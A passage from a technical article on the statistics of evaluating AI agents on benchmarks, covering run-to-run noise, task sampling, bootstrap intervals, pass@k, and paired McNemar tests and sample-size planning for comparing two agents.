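They also advise at least 8 to 16 runs per question to estimate it, and 32 or more on hard questions, because their estimates fell as they added runs. For GPT-5 on the easiest level, the estimate fell from 0.797 with two runs to 0.774 with 64. Most of this drift comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed task averages as the between-task variance. That variance still includes $w/K$ of run noise, so the estimate is too high when $K$ is small. With a true value of 0.774, the formula should give 0.797 at two runs, which matches their result. Subtracting $w/K$ from the variance of the task averages removes the drift.

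In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. The models gave single answers without tools, so they weren't acting as agents. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, the median intraclass correlation was 0.74, and about 80% of problems had the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval for performance on new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

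Those figures depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, which is fairly low. A higher setting would probably make repeats more useful, as would a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty. The value of 0.65 in the 89-task example is within the range for agents on GAIA and FRAMES, but evaluators should measure it for their own agent and benchmark.

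### Spending a fixed budget

An evaluator who can afford $B$ attempts has to divide them between tasks and runs, so $K = B/n$. The variance becomes

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{w}{B}$$

The second term stays the same however the evaluator divides the attempts between tasks and repeated runs, but the first shrinks as $n$ grows. For a claim about tasks in general, it is therefore best to use as many different tasks as possible and run each once. With an intraclass correlation of 0.65 and a pass rate of 60%, five runs of 50 tasks give a standard error of 5.9 points, while a single run of 250 tasks costs about the same and gives 3.1. Someone who runs SWE-bench Verified Mini five times would do better to draw 250 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at random and run each once.

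Once the evaluator has used every task, repeats are the only thing left to buy, unless someone writes new tasks. Zhou and colleagues work out when that is worth the expense. If a new task costs as much to create as $c$ attempts, the most precise design for a given budget has

$$K^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}\,c}$$

runs per task. At an intraclass correlation of 0.65, five runs per task is about right when a new task costs as much as 50 attempts. Tasks that experts write by hand can easily cost more than that, so a benchmark's designers may have good reason to plan several runs. The choice of $K$ also needn't be exact. On their programming problems, five runs is the best choice when a new problem costs about 88 attempts. If it really costs ten times as much, staying at five widens the interval by only 1.3%.

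An evaluator also has to repeat at least some tasks to measure run noise, which is needed to calculate a margin of error for the score on the tasks in the set. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers an evaluator who plans to run 880 coding tasks five times each but can pay for only 1,100 attempts. One of its designs runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. The 220 repeats would show whether an agent's runs always agree. If they do, one run per task already gives the exact score for the full plan.

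### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of how agent results vary between repeated runs. The researchers combined three openly available models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

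The best and worst of the ten full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold scored 23.9% on average, but a researcher who ran it once could have reported anything from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation between full runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On a 50-task subset with the same mix, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, about three times as large, because run noise averages out over fewer tasks.

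Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the noise. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), but its answers can still vary because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing. These differences can change which token is most likely. The standard deviation was no lower at temperature 0 than at the usual setting in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, temperature 0 lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4% and left the standard deviation at 1.0.

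Small differences matter because an agent builds on its own earlier steps. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. In one example, Qwen3-32B tried twice at temperature 0 to add a method to a class in the Django web framework. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. Then, in one run, the agent searched a particular file, inserted the code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and succeeded.

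Bjarnason and colleagues then calculated how many full runs are needed to detect an improvement four times out of five, at a p-value below 0.05. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about 9 full runs of each agent to detect a gain of 2 points and 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. At HAL's median price of about $1,600 per full run, comparing two agents with 9 runs each would cost about $29,000.

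These counts hold the 500 tasks fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Nine full runs can show that one agent is better on those 500, but the other agent might do better on different tasks. A smaller benchmark also needs more runs. With 50 tasks, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 88 full runs of each agent, which is roughly as many attempts as 9 runs of 500 tasks, and the result would apply only to those 50.

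In the extreme case, a team cares about only one task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the accuracy of the finished program. Each of six pairings of scaffold and model was run 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons.

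Repeated runs help more when comparing two agents than when estimating one agent's score. Similar agents tend to do poorly on the same tasks, so subtracting their results task by task cancels much of the between-task variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured run noise and task noise in these differences for many model pairs and found that run noise was usually larger. Averaging several runs can therefore make a comparison much more precise, although each agent's own score remains almost as uncertain as before.

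### Resampling whole tasks

The bootstrap gives a correct interval for repeated runs if it keeps each task's runs together. For 89 tasks with five runs each, the procedure is:

1. Draw 89 tasks at random from the 89, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
2. For each task drawn, take all five of its results.
3. Average them to get a new score.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

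Some of these artificial benchmarks contain more easy tasks and others more hard ones, which imitates choosing different tasks. Each task's average already includes run noise, so no extra step is needed to account for it. Dividing the standard deviation of the 89 task averages by $\sqrt{89}$ and multiplying by 1.96 gives nearly the same interval.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on simulated results for 99 problems with five runs each, modelled on three of their language models. Intervals computed by pooling all 495 results contained the true rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. Bootstrap intervals that resampled whole problems contained it 93.5% to 94.8% of the time, and this rose to 94.9% to 95.6% when the runs within each problem were also resampled. Resampling the runs as well counts a little of the run noise twice, which roughly offsets the tendency of bootstrap intervals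 to be slightly too narrow.

Some benchmarks have other levels besides tasks and runs. D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld, a set of 15 simulated phone apps. Each app has scenarios, such as sending money to a contact. Each scenario comes in many configurations, which differ in the stored data, the colour theme or the starting screen, and the agent attempts each configuration several times. Their hierarchical bootstrap draws scenarios at random within each app, then configurations within each scenario, then runs within each configuration. It computes a score for each app and averages the 15 scores, so each app counts equally regardless of how many scenarios it has.

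D'Oro and colleagues checked the method on simulated data with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs of each, using levels of variation estimated from real results. Redrawing only the runs gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing configurations as well raised the coverage to 56%, and adding scenarios raised it to 95%. Scenarios made a large difference because success rates varied much more between scenarios in the same app (a standard deviation of about 25 points) than between configurations of the same scenario (about 5 points). When they simulated equally hard scenarios, the full procedure's intervals contained the true score every time, so they were wider than necessary.

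### Two published margins for the same scores

Few benchmarks publish margins of error for both the choice of tasks and run noise. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives both and describes the calculation. The benchmark has 100 software tasks written by working engineers. Seven models each attempted every task five times. Because the grader gave partial credit, the formula with $p(1-p)$ doesn't apply directly, but the variance still splits into a task part and a run part.

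The task-sampling margin comes from the spread of the 100 task averages. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated the run-to-run margin from the spread of the five runs' total scores on the benchmark. The last column of the table shows how much a model's score on the same task varied between runs.

| Model | Score | Task-sampling margin | Run-to-run margin | Standard deviation within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
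| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±4.7 | ±1.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | ±4.3 | ±1.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | ±3.3 | ±1.4 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | ±3.7 | ±1.4 | 13.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | ±3.5 | ±1.2 | 10.1 |

The task-sampling margins are two to ten times as wide as the run-to-run margins. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, which is more than the run-to-run margins of ±1.9 and ±1.5 but less than the task-sampling margins of ±4.7 and ±5.5. A reader who saw only the run-to-run margins would probably conclude that Opus is the better software engineer, but the data show only that it did better on these 100 tasks. Even the wider margins apply only if other tasks resemble these, which the benchmark's designers selected because frontier models found them difficult.

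The run-to-run margins are also less reliable than they appear. Claude Fable 5.1 has the smallest margin, at ±0.4, yet its results on individual tasks varied the most. Vrdoljak and colleagues attribute the small margin to variability averaging out across tasks, but this is equally true of the other six models. With 100 tasks and five runs, a within-task standard deviation of 16.9 points implies a margin of at least ±1.5, so Fable's five totals probably fell unusually close together by chance.

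Wang shows that the total scores from five runs can give a poor estimate of run noise. In a simulation with 100 coin-toss questions and five runs, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on how results varied within each question. Coin tosses are the most favourable case for the within-question method, but it is also the better choice on real tasks, and it needs no extra runs.

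### Pass@k and pass^k

Benchmarks that repeat runs often publish two further numbers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If an agent solved a task in $c$ of $m$ runs, the usual estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

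For each task, pass@$k$ is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain at least one success, and pass^$k$ is the share that contain only successes. The benchmark's figure for each measure is the average over tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

Pass@k and pass^k describe how an agent performs over several attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues call them optimistic and pessimistic bounds on performance, but they are not the ends of a confidence interval. Agent A's 20 uncertain tasks give it a pass^5 of 41% and a pass@5 of 79%, not far from its exact 95% interval of 45% to 74%. If A attempted 10,000 tasks of the same mix, the interval would shrink to about one point either side of 60%, while pass^5 and pass@5 would stay the same. Each needs its own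 confidence interval, and resampling whole tasks can provide one.

Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. D'Oro and colleagues argue that it is the wrong measure for an agent that operates apps, because a failed attempt may already have sent a message or moved money. They also show that if every task in a benchmark starts from an identical state, a script that records one successful attempt per task and replays it without checking the screen will get a score equal to the agent's pass@k. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, such a script scored 71.1%, while the model it copied scored 70.6%.

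Subtracting the square of the average pass rate from pass^2 gives the between-task variance. For agent A, that is 0.50 minus 0.36, or 0.14. With two runs of each task, pass^2 is the share of tasks that the agent solved both times, so an evaluator can estimate the intraclass correlation by counting those tasks.

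## Is one agent better than another on the same tasks?

Agent B solved 35 of the 50 tasks and agent A solved 30. The exact 95% intervals are 55% to 82% for B and 45% to 74% for A, which overlap for most of their length. It is fair to call this comparison a draw, but overlapping intervals are a poor reason to do so, though many readers would rely on them.

### Why overlapping intervals prove little

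Suppose two agents' scores are independent and each has a standard error of $s$. Each 95% interval extends $1.96s$ to either side of the score, so the intervals overlap unless the scores differ by more than $3.92s$. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, not $2s$, and a gap of $2.77s$ is enough for a p-value of 0.05. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is equivalent to requiring a p-value below about 0.006. Separated intervals are therefore good evidence of a difference, but a difference can also be statistically significant when the intervals overlap.

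The overlap rule also doesn't account for both agents attempting the same tasks. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo et al., 2026) tested eleven combinations of model and scaffold on 110 tasks in the Unreal game engine, with one run per task. Claude Fable 5 solved 46.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 31.8%, both at their maximum effort setting. Their intervals, roughly 37% to 56% and 23% to 41%, overlap. A test that treats the two scores as independent gives a p-value of 0.025, and one that compares the agents task by task gives 0.003. Neither p-value is adjusted for the other 54 pairs in the study, and that adjustment matters when someone ranks a whole leaderboard.

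### What running the same tasks removes

A comparison of two agents on the same tasks starts from a table of four counts.

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| A fails | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The discordant tasks are the 13 that only one agent solved. The agents got the same result on the other 37, usually because the task was easy for both or hard for both.

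If each result counts as 1 or 0, the variance of the gap between the two scores is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. Here both agents succeed on the same 52% of tasks. If their successes were independent, this share would be $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42\%$, so the covariance is $0.52 - 0.42 = 0.10$. The variance of the per-task difference is $0.24 + 0.21 - 0.20 = 0.25$, and the standard error of the 10-point gap is 7.1 points. Without the covariance term, it would be 9.5 points. If the agents had attempted separate sets of tasks, each would have needed 90 tasks instead of 50 to reach a standard error of 7.1 points.

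*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured this gain for 40 comparisons between small open models on four question-answering benchmarks. For the median comparison, a standard unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired design. The gain ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and was close to $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. For A and B, $\rho$ is 0.45 and the gain is 1.8.

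Those models answered single questions and weren't acting as agents, but the gain for agents appears similar. The counts that La and colleagues publish for their top four agents imply gains of 1.6 to 2.9 across the six pairs. The largest gain is between two effort settings of the same model, GPT-5.5, as expected if similar agents find the same tasks hard. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang found that the variance of the difference between two agents' scores is usually about the same as the variance of one agent's score, or roughly half the unpaired figure. Readers who have only the published scores can use this to make a quick estimate. For A and B, it gives a standard error of 6.9 points, close to the actual 7.1.

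Pairing removes only the effect of task difficulty that the agents share. The comparison still includes each agent's variation between runs and any differences in what each agent is good at.

### Thirteen coin tosses

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for such a table in 1947. Let $\pi_A$ be the probability that A alone solves a randomly drawn task, and $\pi_B$ the probability that B alone solves it. The tasks that both solve add equally to both success rates, so the difference between the rates is $\pi_B - \pi_A$. If the agents are equally good, $\pi_A = \pi_B$, and the probability that a discordant task went to B is

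$$\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_A+\pi_B}=\frac{1}{2}$$

Each discordant task is then a fair coin toss. With $m$ discordant tasks, of which the less successful agent won $k$, the exact two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\frac{1}{2^m}$$

with a maximum of 1. For A and B, $m$ is 13 and $k$ is 4. Thirteen tosses have 8,192 possible sequences, and 1,093 of them contain four or fewer heads. That is 13.3%, and doubling it to include equally lopsided results in A's favour gives 0.27.

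If the claim is only about these 50 tasks, the agents could be equal on average even though A is better at some tasks and B at others. The discordant tasks (those only one agent solves) would then tend to split more evenly between the agents than coin tosses would, so the test would produce false positives less often than its stated rate.

The 37 tasks with matching results don't appear in the formula. A split of 9 to 4 gives a p-value of 0.27 whether the benchmark has 50 tasks or 5,000, though the gap between the agents would be 10 points in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A benchmark can therefore have many tasks and still contain little information about which of two agents is better. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compares eight agents on 265 tasks. Every agent but one found at least 90% of the vulnerabilities that six or seven of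 the other agents found. The agents differed more on the vulnerabilities that only one to three others found, of which the top four found 48% to 57% and the next three 10% to 19%. Exact McNemar tests showed no significant difference between any two of the top four.

### The six-task floor

For a given number of discordant tasks $m$, the p-value is lowest when one agent wins all of them. It is then $2/2^m$, which is 0.0625 for five tasks and 0.031 for six, so significance at 0.05 requires at least six discordant tasks. With one run per task, a gap smaller than six tasks is never significant at that level, however many tasks are discordant. On a 50-task benchmark, six tasks are 12 percentage points.

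In practice, each agent almost always solves some tasks that the other fails, and every such task for the weaker agent raises the number that the stronger agent alone must solve for the difference to be significant. If A alone solves four tasks, B alone has to solve 13, which is a gap of 18 points on 50 tasks. The table shows the smallest gap that can be significant for three benchmark sizes, along with the gap needed if the agents get different results on about a fifth of the tasks.

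| Tasks | Smallest gap that can reach p < 0.05 | Gap needed when a fifth of tasks are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.0 points | 16.0 points (9 tasks against 1) |
| 89 | 6.7 points | 11.2 points (14 against 4) |
| 500 | 1.2 points | 4.4 points (61 against 39) |

The minimum gap needed for significance is useful when a developer publishes only total scores. If two agents score 60% and 70% on the same 50 tasks, a reader can't tell how many tasks only one agent solved. But the gap is five tasks, which can't be significant in the exact test under any arrangement of the results. This minimum applies to the gap observed in the results. A benchmark needs more tasks to be likely to detect a true gap of the same size.

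### Exact, mid-p or chi-square

Because the number of wins is a whole number, the exact test's false positive rate is rarely as high as the 5% allowed. With 13 discordant tasks, a split of 10 to 3 has a p-value of 0.09, and the next possible split, 11 to 2, has a p-value of 0.02. The test would therefore find a difference between two equal agents only 2% of the time. This stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to detect.

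The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split in each tail. For A and B, that means subtracting the probability of exactly four wins in 13 tosses, 0.087, from 0.267, which leaves 0.18. The chi-square version replaces the coin tosses with a normal curve. It divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

$$z=\frac{9-4}{\sqrt{9+4}}=1.39$$

The p-value is 0.17. Some textbooks add a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before dividing and raises the p-value back to 0.27.

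Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these versions for clinical research. They calculated each version's false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, going through every possible outcome instead of simulating. They also applied the versions to a study in which doctors tested 21 children's airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had overreactive airways only after the transplant, and one only before. The last column of the table shows how many pairs each version needs, on average, to detect a 25-point difference four times out of five.

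| Version | p-value, 9 against 4 | p-value, 7 against 1 | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.27 | 0.070 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 0.18 | 0.039 | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Chi-square | 0.17 | 0.034 | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
| Chi-square, corrected | 0.27 | 0.077 | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |

Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact or continuity-corrected versions of McNemar's test. They recommend the mid-p version, whose false positive rate is not guaranteed to stay below 5% but never exceeded it in their scenarios. They also recommend the uncorrected chi-square version for anyone who can accept a rate slightly above 5%. The average false positive rates they report are low because their scenarios include many success rates close to 0% or 100%.

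Agent researchers often follow an older rule that calls for the exact test when there are fewer than about 25 discordant pairs. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) cites this rule as its reason for using the exact test. The clinical results don't support the rule. The chi-square test's false positive rate exceeded 5% in only 3.7% of the scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs, compared with 52% of those with 65 to 100, and never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

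The exact test is still useful when a claim depends on very few discordant tasks. If one agent wins all four discordant tasks, the chi-square p-value is 0.046, although four fair coins all land the same way 12.5% of the time. The overall error rate stays near 5% because equal agents with few discordant tasks often split them or have fewer than four, but that does little to help a reader judge one particular sweep of four. Mid-p seems better for routine comparisons, where six fewer tasks can save real money. The exact test suits a public claim that one agent is better, since anyone can check it by counting coin-toss outcomes.

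Evaluators should choose a version of the test before seeing the results, because the choice can determine whether a difference is significant. Kotawala found an example in Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, a question-answering benchmark with 10,042 questions about how everyday situations continue. Only Gemma was right on 295 questions, and only Llama was right on 249. The p-value is 0.049 with the chi-square and mid-p versions but 0.054 with the exact test, so an evaluator could report either a winner or a tie from the same data. With 544 discordant questions, the versions still give similar p-values. They differ much more on a small agent benchmark, as the transplant study shows.

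### How big is the gap?

A customer can't tell from a p-value of 0.27 whether B might be much better than A, so a comparison also needs an interval for the gap. The simplest is the Wald interval, which for A and B runs from −3.9 to +23.9 points. Like the Wald interval for a single score, it fails in extreme cases, such as when two agents solve exactly the same tasks and its width is zero.

Converting an exact interval for B's share of wins into an interval for the gap is no better, because it ignores that another set of tasks would have more or fewer discordant ones. B won 9 of the 13 discordant tasks, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for its share is 38.6% to 90.9%. If 13 of every 50 tasks were always discordant, this would correspond to a gap of −5.9 to +21.3 points. If B had won six discordant tasks and lost none, the upper limit would be 12 points, the same as the observed gap, at any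 level of confidence.

Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, tested ten methods in 9,100 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. On average, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true difference 85% of the time, and the converted exact interval 78%. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals of the two scores and adjusts for their correlation. Its coverage averaged 96.7% and never fell below 90%.

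B's Wilson interval runs from 56.2% to 80.9%, which is $l_B = 13.8$ points below its score and $u_B = 10.9$ above. A's runs from 46.2% to 72.4%, so $l_A = 13.8$ and $u_A = 12.4$. The correlation comes from the four counts in the table, reduced slightly by subtracting half the number of tasks:

$$\hat\phi=\frac{26\times 11-9\times 4-25}{\sqrt{35\times 15\times 30\times 20}}=0.40$$

If the numerator becomes negative after the subtraction, $\hat\phi$ is set to zero. When $26\times 11-9\times 4$ is already negative, the subtraction doesn't apply. The limits for B's lead are

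$$10-\sqrt{l_B^2-2\hat\phi\, l_B u_A+u_A^2}=-4.4, \qquad 10+\sqrt{u_B^2-2\hat\phi\, u_B l_A+l_A^2}=23.7$$

The results are compatible with B being anywhere from 4 points worse than A to 24 points better. A customer who would switch agents for a 5-point improvement can't tell from these results whether B offers one.

### Several runs per task

When both agents attempt each task several times, each task gives one number, the difference between the agents' pass rates on it. If B solves a task four times out of five and A solves it twice, the difference is 0.4. The average of these differences across tasks is the gap between the agents' scores. The standard error of that gap is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Repeated runs of a task shouldn't go into a McNemar table as separate pairs, because they aren't independent.

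A's run noise is 0.10 per task, and B's may well be similar. Run noise would then account for 0.20 of the 0.25 variance in their differences, and the other 0.05 would come from B's lead being larger on some tasks than on others. Running each agent five times on each task would reduce the variance of the differences to 0.09 and the standard error from 7.1 points to 4.2. If the gap stayed at 10 points, its p-value would be about 0.02. If the claim is about tasks in general, the same runs would reduce the standard error of A's own score only from 6.9 points to 5.7.

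Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. In an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem, two models that each solve about half the problems need a gap of 11 points for a p-value below 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A permutation test extends the coin-toss argument to repeated runs:

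1. Calculate the average of the per-task differences.
2. Toss a coin for each task, and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands heads.
3. Average the new differences, and repeat several thousand times.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

Reversing a sign means swapping the agents' names on that task, which should make no difference if the agents are interchangeable. Kotawala notes that with one run per task, this test is the same as the exact McNemar test. With several runs per task, at least six tasks still have to differ for the p-value to fall below 0.05, but the gap can be much smaller. If each agent gets five runs per task, and B solves six tasks one more time than A and matches A on the other 44, the gap is 2.4 points and the p-value is 0.031.

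A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the gap between two agents' scores. It resamples whole tasks, keeps both agents' runs for each task drawn, and recalculates the difference each time. It also works for partial credit and for scores that aren't simple averages. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns against using the bootstrap on a handful of observations, citing a reinforcement-learning experiment in which it produced about 10% false positives instead of the intended 5% with fewer than ten runs.

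Jarmak also describes a lead that nearly disappeared with repeated runs. In a single run of five coding tasks, one configuration of an agent scored 0.054 higher than another on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a lead of 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each task with each configuration, the average lead was 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the two configurations scored the same on the task that had shown the large lead. With only five tasks, the permutation test's p-value can't fall below 0.0625, so the difference could not have been significant however many times the agents attempted each task.

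### Faults that look like differences

The coin-toss argument assumes that each discordant task is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the connection to B's model fails for an hour, and B fails six tasks that both agents would otherwise have solved. If the agents' results match on every other task, A leads six to none and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031), even though a single network failure caused all six losses.

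Evaluators handle such faults differently. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* counts missing and failed runs as misses. La and colleagues reran attempts lost to infrastructure faults or usage limits, but graded timeouts as failures. The first rule suits a customer who cares about the whole service, outages included, while the second comes closer to measuring the agent itself. Evaluators need to choose the rule in advance and apply it to both agents, because someone who reruns only suspicious failures will tend to favour the agent they expected to win.

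Both agents also have to start from the same version of each task. In one of Jarmak's planned experiments, one agent would have received a modified copy of each code repository and the other the original. Jarmak judged the pairing invalid because the tasks had the same labels but different starting points. Comparing a new score with one from before a benchmark's maintainers repaired its tasks creates the same problem.

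Sometimes the headline scores and the paired test don't cover the same tasks. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that 9.5% of the answers from each of two agents met the reviewers' criteria for acceptance, compared with 21.4% from a third. On the 70 prompts where all three agents had grades, no pair differed significantly, and the prompts where only one agent in a pair was accepted split evenly between the two. An even split means equal acceptance rates, so the 12-point gap can't come from those 70 prompts. A rate of 9.5% isn't possible on 70 prompts either, since six acceptances make 8.6% and seven make 10%. The headline rates apparently come from a different set of prompts, so the paired test provides little evidence about them.

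Related tasks also make the gap between two agents' scores less certain, because their disagreements can cluster by subject or software project. Kotawala found an extreme case on MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Two neighbouring models on its leaderboard were 6.6 points apart, but the gap came mainly from certain subjects. Accounting for this clustering multiplied the variance of the gap by 31.5, so the 12,032 questions gave about as much information on it as 380 unrelated ones.

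## How many tasks are needed, and can a test stop early?

Agent B solved five more of the 50 tasks than agent A, and the exact test gave a p-value of 0.27. With 50 tasks, the test detects a true 10-point lead only about 20% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 200 tasks, assuming that one agent kept succeeding where the other failed on the same share of tasks as in the first 50.

### From a gap to a number of tasks

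Give each task a value of +1 if only B solves it, −1 if only A solves it, and 0 otherwise. Let $g$ be the true gap between the agents and $d$ the share of discordant tasks. The average value is $g$. The squared value is 1 on discordant tasks and 0 on the rest, so its average is $d$, and the variance is $d - g^2$. With $N$ tasks, the observed gap has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{N}}$$

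A test at the 0.05 level finds a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gaps scatter around the true one, and 80% of them are higher than 0.84 standard errors below it. For a power of 80%, the true gap therefore has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-g^2)}{g^2}$$

| Share of discordant tasks | 10-point gap | 5-point gap | 2-point gap |
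|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 tasks | 310 tasks | 1,950 tasks |
| 20% | 150 tasks | 620 tasks | 3,900 tasks |
| 30% | 230 tasks | 930 tasks | 5,900 tasks |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, and doubling the share of tasks on which the two agents disagree roughly doubles that number. A and B disagreed on 26% of their tasks, so detecting a 10-point gap between them would take 196 tasks.

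Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of question-answering models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. For each pair, he drew 1,000 random samples of the recommended size from the real results and ran McNemar's test on each. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. The rate fell to about 70% with a fifth fewer questions and rose to 88% or 89% with a fifth more.

The cost rises in proportion to the number of tasks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices of $715 to $935 for one frontier model to attempt all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once. At those prices, comparing two agents on 620 similar tasks would cost about $1,800 to $2,300. Detecting a 2-point gap would take nearly eight times as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified has and cost $11,000 to $15,000.

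### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

Most evaluators can't choose the number of tasks, because they use an existing benchmark. They can solve the same equation for the gap instead, which gives the minimum detectable difference:

$$g_{\text{min}} = \sqrt{\frac{7.85\,d}{N+7.85}}$$

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80, computed before rounding.

| Tasks | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
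|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | none | 16.5 points | 20.2 points |
| 89 | 9.0 points | 12.7 points | 15.6 points |
| 500 | 3.9 points | 5.6 points | 6.8 points |

With 50 tasks, 10% of them discordant, the formula gives a smallest detectable gap of 11.6 points, but the gap can't be larger than the share of tasks on which the agents disagree, which is 10 points here. Even if B won every discordant task, 50 tasks would be too few to give an 80% chance of detecting its lead.

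These figures are for one run per task. With five runs per task, the variance of the differences between A and B would fall from 0.25 to 0.09, and the minimum detectable difference on 89 tasks would fall from about 15 points to 9. The top five entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard in September were only 1.6 points apart.

Exact tests need somewhat more tasks than the formula gives, because their threshold is stricter. Kotawala's simulations used 500 questions and gaps chosen to give 80% power. The chi-square and mid-p versions of McNemar's test had a median power of 79%, and the exact version had 76%. The exact version needs about a tenth more tasks to reach 80%. The loss of power is larger on small benchmarks. With 50 tasks, 20% of them discordant, the exact test detects a 16.5-point gap only 72% of the time and needs a gap of about 17.6 points to reach 80%.

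### Guessing how often two agents will disagree

To use the formula, the evaluator needs an estimate of $d$ before the experiment. This usually comes from a pilot in which both agents attempt a few dozen tasks and the evaluator counts the discordant ones, but it is rough. If the 50 tasks that A and B attempted were a pilot, the 13 discordant tasks would give an exact confidence interval for $d$ of about 15% to 40%, so detecting a 10-point gap could take 110 to 310 tasks. A cautious evaluator would plan with a value of $d$ from the upper half of its interval.

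The pilot tasks can stay in the final comparison if the evaluator chooses $N$ after looking only at how many were discordant, not at which agent won them. If the agents are equal, each has an even chance of winning any discordant task, however many there are, so choosing $N$ from that count doesn't favour either agent. Choosing $N$ after seeing the winners would bias the comparison.

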